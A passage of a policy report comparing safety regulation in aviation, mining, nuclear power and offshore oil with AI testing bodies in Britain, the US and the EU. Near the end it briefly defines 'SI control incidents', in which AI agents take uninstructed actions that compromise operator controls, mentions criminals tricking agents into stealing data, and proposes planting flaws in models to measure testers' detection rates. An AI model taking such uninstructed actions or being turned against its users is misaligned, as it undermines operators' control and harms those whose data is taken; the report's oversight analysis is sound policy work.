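After the crashes, Congress reformed delegation but did not abolish it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act barred companies from putting undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA or giving them conflicting work. The FAA must now approve these employees individually and assign its own safety advisers to them. The agency may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also required large manufacturers to have safety management systems, gave their workers whistleblower protection, and repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to work faster.

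A year after the law passed, the Senate committee's staff reported that undue pressure persisted and that the FAA had missed a deadline for reviewing whether it had enough experts. One whistleblower, Richard Kucera, who had worked on jet engines at GE Aviation, described having to prepare engines to pass a test and also conduct the test on the FAA's behalf. Splitting the FAA would not have removed that conflict of interest, because it was inside the company.

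### An accident investigator outside the regulator

American aviation has one fully separate safety body, the NTSB. Congress created it in 1967 but attached it to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. A later law made it completely independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely.

The NTSB's independence from the FAA separates investigation from regulation, rather than promotion from regulation. The NTSB has no industry to promote, but it also can't write rules, ground planes or fine anyone. It can publish findings and make recommendations, an example of what Biber calls "agency as lobbyist". According to Mihm, the FAA declined in the 1970s and 1980s to follow the NTSB's advice on subjects such as lavatory smoke detectors, de-icing and runway lighting. Critics called the FAA the "tombstone agency" because it often acted only after people had died.

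Mihm would give a single agency, most likely the NTSB, the power to make and enforce safety rules, and leave the FAA to promote the industry. That would separate promotion from safety regulation, but the NTSB would then investigate crashes that its rules had failed to prevent, and Congress would lose an investigator with no decisions of its own to defend.

### The door plug and the collision near Washington

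In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025 the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision, but it also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix a repeated problem with how workers removed parts. The 2020 reforms dealt mostly with how the FAA approves designs, whereas this failure happened in manufacturing.

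The FAA responded by barring Boeing from raising production of the 737 MAX above 38 planes a month, a limit it kept until October 2025, and by putting more inspectors in the factory. Mike Whitaker, its head at the time, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing certify some finished planes again. A regulator that keeps some promotional duties can evidently hold back its industry's biggest manufacturer, at least after a frightening accident.

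On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter route passed under the approach to a runway, with as little as 75 feet of vertical separation in places. The NTSB found that planes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA already had the data on these precursor events before the collision.

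In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting the route there, not reviewing it regularly, and failing to act on warnings. It also found that controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, a practice that kept traffic moving. The helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet also contributed.

The conflict here was different from the one at Boeing, because the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety. Officials who wanted fewer delays worked for the same agency as officials who were supposed to notice the danger. Removing every promotional word from the FAA's statute would not have changed that. Canada moved air traffic control to a separate company in 1996, and Britain did so in 2001. A separate regulator might have challenged the helicopter route sooner, but only if it had analysed the data, which the FAA could also have done.

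## What the evidence implies for AI safety bodies

The FAA kept some promotional duties, but it could still ground an airliner or limit how many planes Boeing built. Most public bodies that work on AI safety have no such power. They test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, with the developers' permission and then give advice. Moving such a body away from its ministry's promotional work would do little to separate promotion from regulation, because the body does almost no regulating.

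### Where the AI bodies sit

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also leads the government's plans to expand the AI industry. The institute tests whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and whether their safeguards work. It isn't a regulator, so it can't order a company to change anything.

The American equivalent is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose mission is "to promote U.S. innovation", according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" against innovators in the name of national security (Commerce Department, *Statement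 from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as in 2025. CAISSI evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. The American testers must therefore promote the industry themselves, whereas the British testers only share a ministry with promoters.

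*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order from June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, the task of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director makes this decision using classified tests of hacking ability. Companies may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence.

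The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The AI Office also supports AI research and adoption, which makes it a combined regulator, even though European law requires countries to keep offshore safety regulation independent of economic development.

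In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it and of AI policy generally. The force is meant to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, so he now has both a promotional job and an enforcement one, although the leaders' agencies remain separate.

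| Body | Promotional duties | Budget source | Staff | Access to models | Power to compel, fine or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own, but its ministry promotes AI | The ministry; roughly \$80 million a year | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US CAISSI (Commerce) | Resisting foreign regulation; US dominance of standards | Congress, through NIST; up to \$10 million in fiscal 2026 | Small, with no permanent head | Voluntary agreements | None |
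| US National Security Agency, under the June order | None in the order, though its department wants to use the models | Existing defence funds | Existing staff | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Decides which models are covered, but can't block a release under the order |
| European Commission's AI Office | Supporting AI research and adoption | EU budget, through the Commission | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand information and test models | Fines; can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
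| US Super Intelligence Force | Keeping the United States ahead | None announced | Led by four officials who have other jobs | None announced | None announced |

The British budget is an estimate based on *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), which reported that CAISSI's \$10 million budget is about one-eighth as large.

The American government can do more when alarmed than the table suggests. The administration has required Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But politicians, rather than the people who test models, make such decisions. Companies can't easily predict these decisions, and a later government could choose not to intervene.

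### Arguments for more independence

Critics of the American arrangement mainly worry about political control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its last permanent director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lost the job within days of getting it.

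The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has a narrower complaint, that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess models instead, with government agencies still making the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They do depend on the defence department, however, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

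In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a broad AI bill and a single regulator. Existing regulators currently apply their own laws to AI in areas such as privacy and broadcasting. A single regulator could close gaps between them, but it would still be combined with promotion if ministers put it in the department that promotes AI. Merging regulators and separating them from promotion are different reforms, although Britain's 1991 transfer of offshore safety regulation did both.

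Some of the industry also wants binding standards. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, asked the newly elected Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

### Arguments for keeping safety and growth together

When Lutnick renamed the American institute, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. In a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group called the survival of the institute's core mission a sign of bipartisan support for keeping American leadership in AI while monitoring what the technology can do. This is a political argument for combining promotion and safety testing, because a body that does both may survive a change of government that would have abolished one devoted only to safety.

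A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders should be closer to the people who decide AI policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. Under the reported plan, three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and cyber director. Supporters of closer ties also hope the center would gain prominence and money.

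They may be right that a president listens more to people who work nearby. The American offshore safety bureau gained similar access in 2011, when its head got a regular seat at the department's meetings. But that official represented a separate bureau, while CAISSI's officials would join the staff of the people they advise.

Clayton defends cooperation with industry by pointing to American financial regulators, such as the Federal Reserve, which developed their risk models jointly with the companies they oversee (El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*). The comparison omits the important fact that those regulators can punish companies that ignore the models.

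The argument that safety staff need a ministry's expertise is unusually weak for AI. Britain kept offshore safety in its energy ministry because inspectors needed the ministry's geologists. AI testers mostly need the developers' models and records, which a ministry's growth staff don't have. A ministry that buys computing power for public research can share it with testers whether or not they work for the ministry. The British institute would therefore probably lose little technical knowledge by leaving its ministry, though it wouldn't gain any legal power either.

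### Applying the evidence industry by industry

Evidence from mining suggests that binding rules and frequent inspections can improve safety even before regulation is separated from promotion, as they seem to have done in American coal mines after the 1969 law.

The closest AI proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. It would make companies give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, extendable by another 30, and a company could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead with the release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

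That exception makes staffing as important as the legal power, because an understaffed regulator can be lenient without intending to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review takes eight experts a month and the agency has 24 experts, so it can review three models a month. If companies submit five a month, two out of every five will eventually be released unreviewed, and the extension will only delay this.

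The United States spends far less than such work would need. Congress gave the center up to \$10 million for fiscal 2026. A House committee has approved a bill to write the center into law with \$20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for \$100 million, which he later withdrew (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs at least \$84 million a year for the tasks the White House has given it, about what Britain spends.

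**Nuclear power** suggests that AI safety bodies should pay attention to publication and expertise. From outside, CAISI's silence looks like the Atomic Energy Commission's attempt to hide disappointing cooling tests, but a staff shortage could explain it as well as political pressure could. In late November, its web page featured an assessment of a Chinese company's model, released in June. A body with a duty to promote American technology has a reason to publish the faults of foreign models first, though one web page is weak evidence that CAISI does this. Japan's new nuclear regulator seems to have resisted pressure partly because it had its own experts, which supports hiring testers for long careers, wherever in government the agency is placed.

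Evidence from offshore oil suggests that which department houses a regulator matters less than who heads the government. The American split of 2011 left safety and leasing under the same Interior secretary, and recorded violations dropped soon after a president who wanted more drilling took office. If CAISI moved from Commerce to the White House, it would no longer answer to the commerce secretary, but it would be closer to a president who has ruled out federal AI regulation. Review by the NSA would create a different conflict, because the reviewer would belong to a department that is also eager to use the models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

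The FAA's history suggests that deleting promotional words from CAISI's duties would change little by itself. Congress deleted similar words from the FAA's duties in 1996, and the agency went on delegating more of its work to Boeing. The more useful lesson from Boeing is about access to technical information. The FAA's technical staff did not fully understand the 737 MAX's software, and today AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see.

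The case for structural separation is strongest for the European AI Office. It can fine the same companies that other Commission staff are trying to help, and Carrigan found that agencies perform worse when they have to both support and restrain the same people. The Commission could reduce that conflict by moving enforcement to a body outside the department that runs its AI programmes. However, the evidence for any benefit is about how well agencies work, and there is little evidence on how many accidents they prevent.

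For the British and American testing bodies, legal access to models, more testers and binding rules deserve priority, because each has some support that doesn't depend on a change of agency. If a government later gives one of these bodies the power to refuse a release, it would be sensible to remove the body's promotional duties at the same time. That would cause little disruption, since the body would still be small and few of its tasks would depend on the staff who work on growth.

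### Where the analogy fails

**AI has no agreed accident rate.** Mining agencies count deaths, but there is no comparable count for AI, and most AI harms aren't fatal. In October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency at least produced definitions. In an "SI control incident", AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These are precursor events, like gas leaks and reactor shutdowns.

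The definition leaves out a lot, however. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the theft is not primarily a control incident. A company's control incidents could fall while criminals used its model more and more. Reporting is also voluntary, although the Super Intelligence Force's reported charter includes studying whether to require companies to report breaches (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

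**There are few developers.** The United States had thousands of mines, so researchers could compare mines that inspectors visited more with those they visited less. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, which is too few for a similar comparison. State laws don't provide a comparison either, because a company usually sells the same model in every state, so a strict law in California may change the model that people use in Texas. But with so few frontier developers, a regulator could station people permanently at each one, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every nuclear plant.

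**The technology changes quickly.** Regulators can spend years improving the safety of a reactor that runs for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. Tests also become outdated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older evaluations checked only whether an agent's final answer was right, which would miss a huge mistake it made along the way. If the number of recorded failures rises, the cause might be a better test, a more capable model or more careless companies.

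**AI companies hold most of the expertise.** Boeing also knew more than its regulator, but aviation had public accident investigators and decades of engineering standards. In AI, a government tester may depend on the developer to learn how the model was trained and what went wrong inside the company. A separate agency would be independent but badly informed unless it had the right to demand records of both.

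**Companies choose and pay their auditors.** In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. These auditors are more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but the company still pays them. The small number of developers makes this conflict of interest worse. An auditor with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an auditor with six could lose a sixth of its income for an honest bad report.

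Neither the accord nor the Force's published tasks assign anyone to check that the companies keep their promises. Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Splitting a government agency would not solve these problems, because the conflict of interest is between the auditor and its client. Legislators could reduce that conflict by having a public body choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company.

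### What to record now

Britain's data on offshore gas leaks begin only after it moved its offshore safety inspectors to a different agency, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. AI safety bodies could avoid this problem by recording a few safety indicators before any reform.

The most basic data are the number of control incidents and near-misses and how much companies use their agents. If a company reports 20 incidents in a year when its agents worked 2 million hours, and 40 in a year when they worked 8 million, the count has doubled but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per million hours. A faster agent does more in an hour, so it would be better to record the number of tasks as well. Misuse by criminals should be counted separately. Each record should also note who found the problem, because a company that discovers its own failures is in a different position from one that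 learns of them from its victims.

Testers also need to know how much they miss. AI has an advantage over mining here, because a developer can deliberately build a flaw into a copy of a model and see whether the testers notice. If they find 14 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find 35 real flaws, the total number of real flaws is roughly

$$\frac{35}{14/20} = 50$$

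so they have probably missed about 15. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder, so 50 is more likely to be too low than too high. But if the same exercise takes place every year, it can show whether a reorganised agency has become better or worse at its job.

Several other records would show whether a reform changed the regulator's behaviour:

- The date on which testers asked for each model, the date they got it, what the company withheld, and whether the version they tested was the one it released.
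- Every recommendation the testers made, whether the company followed it, and whether a senior official or minister overruled them.
- The number of technical testers, counted separately from staff who work on standards or promotion, with the jobs they held before and took afterwards.
- Which findings the agency published, how long this took, and whether it treated American and foreign models alike.
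- What each company paid its auditor, and whether it replaced the auditor after a critical report.

The NSA's threshold could allow a better comparison than was possible in most of the industries. Models just above and just below it are probably much alike, but only those above it get a government review. If serious incidents were rarer among the models just above the threshold, the reviews would be a plausible reason. But companies may decline to take part, and those that volunteer may be the careful ones. The threshold is also classified, so only researchers with security clearances could do the work.

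Somebody other than the agency should keep these records. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the American review process were confidential. The merged offshore regulator dropped its yearly table of deaths and inspections just when people needed it to judge the merger. Congress could have the Government Accountability Office collect the figures and publish whatever is not secret. That requirement would fit well in the House bill that would put CAISI into law.
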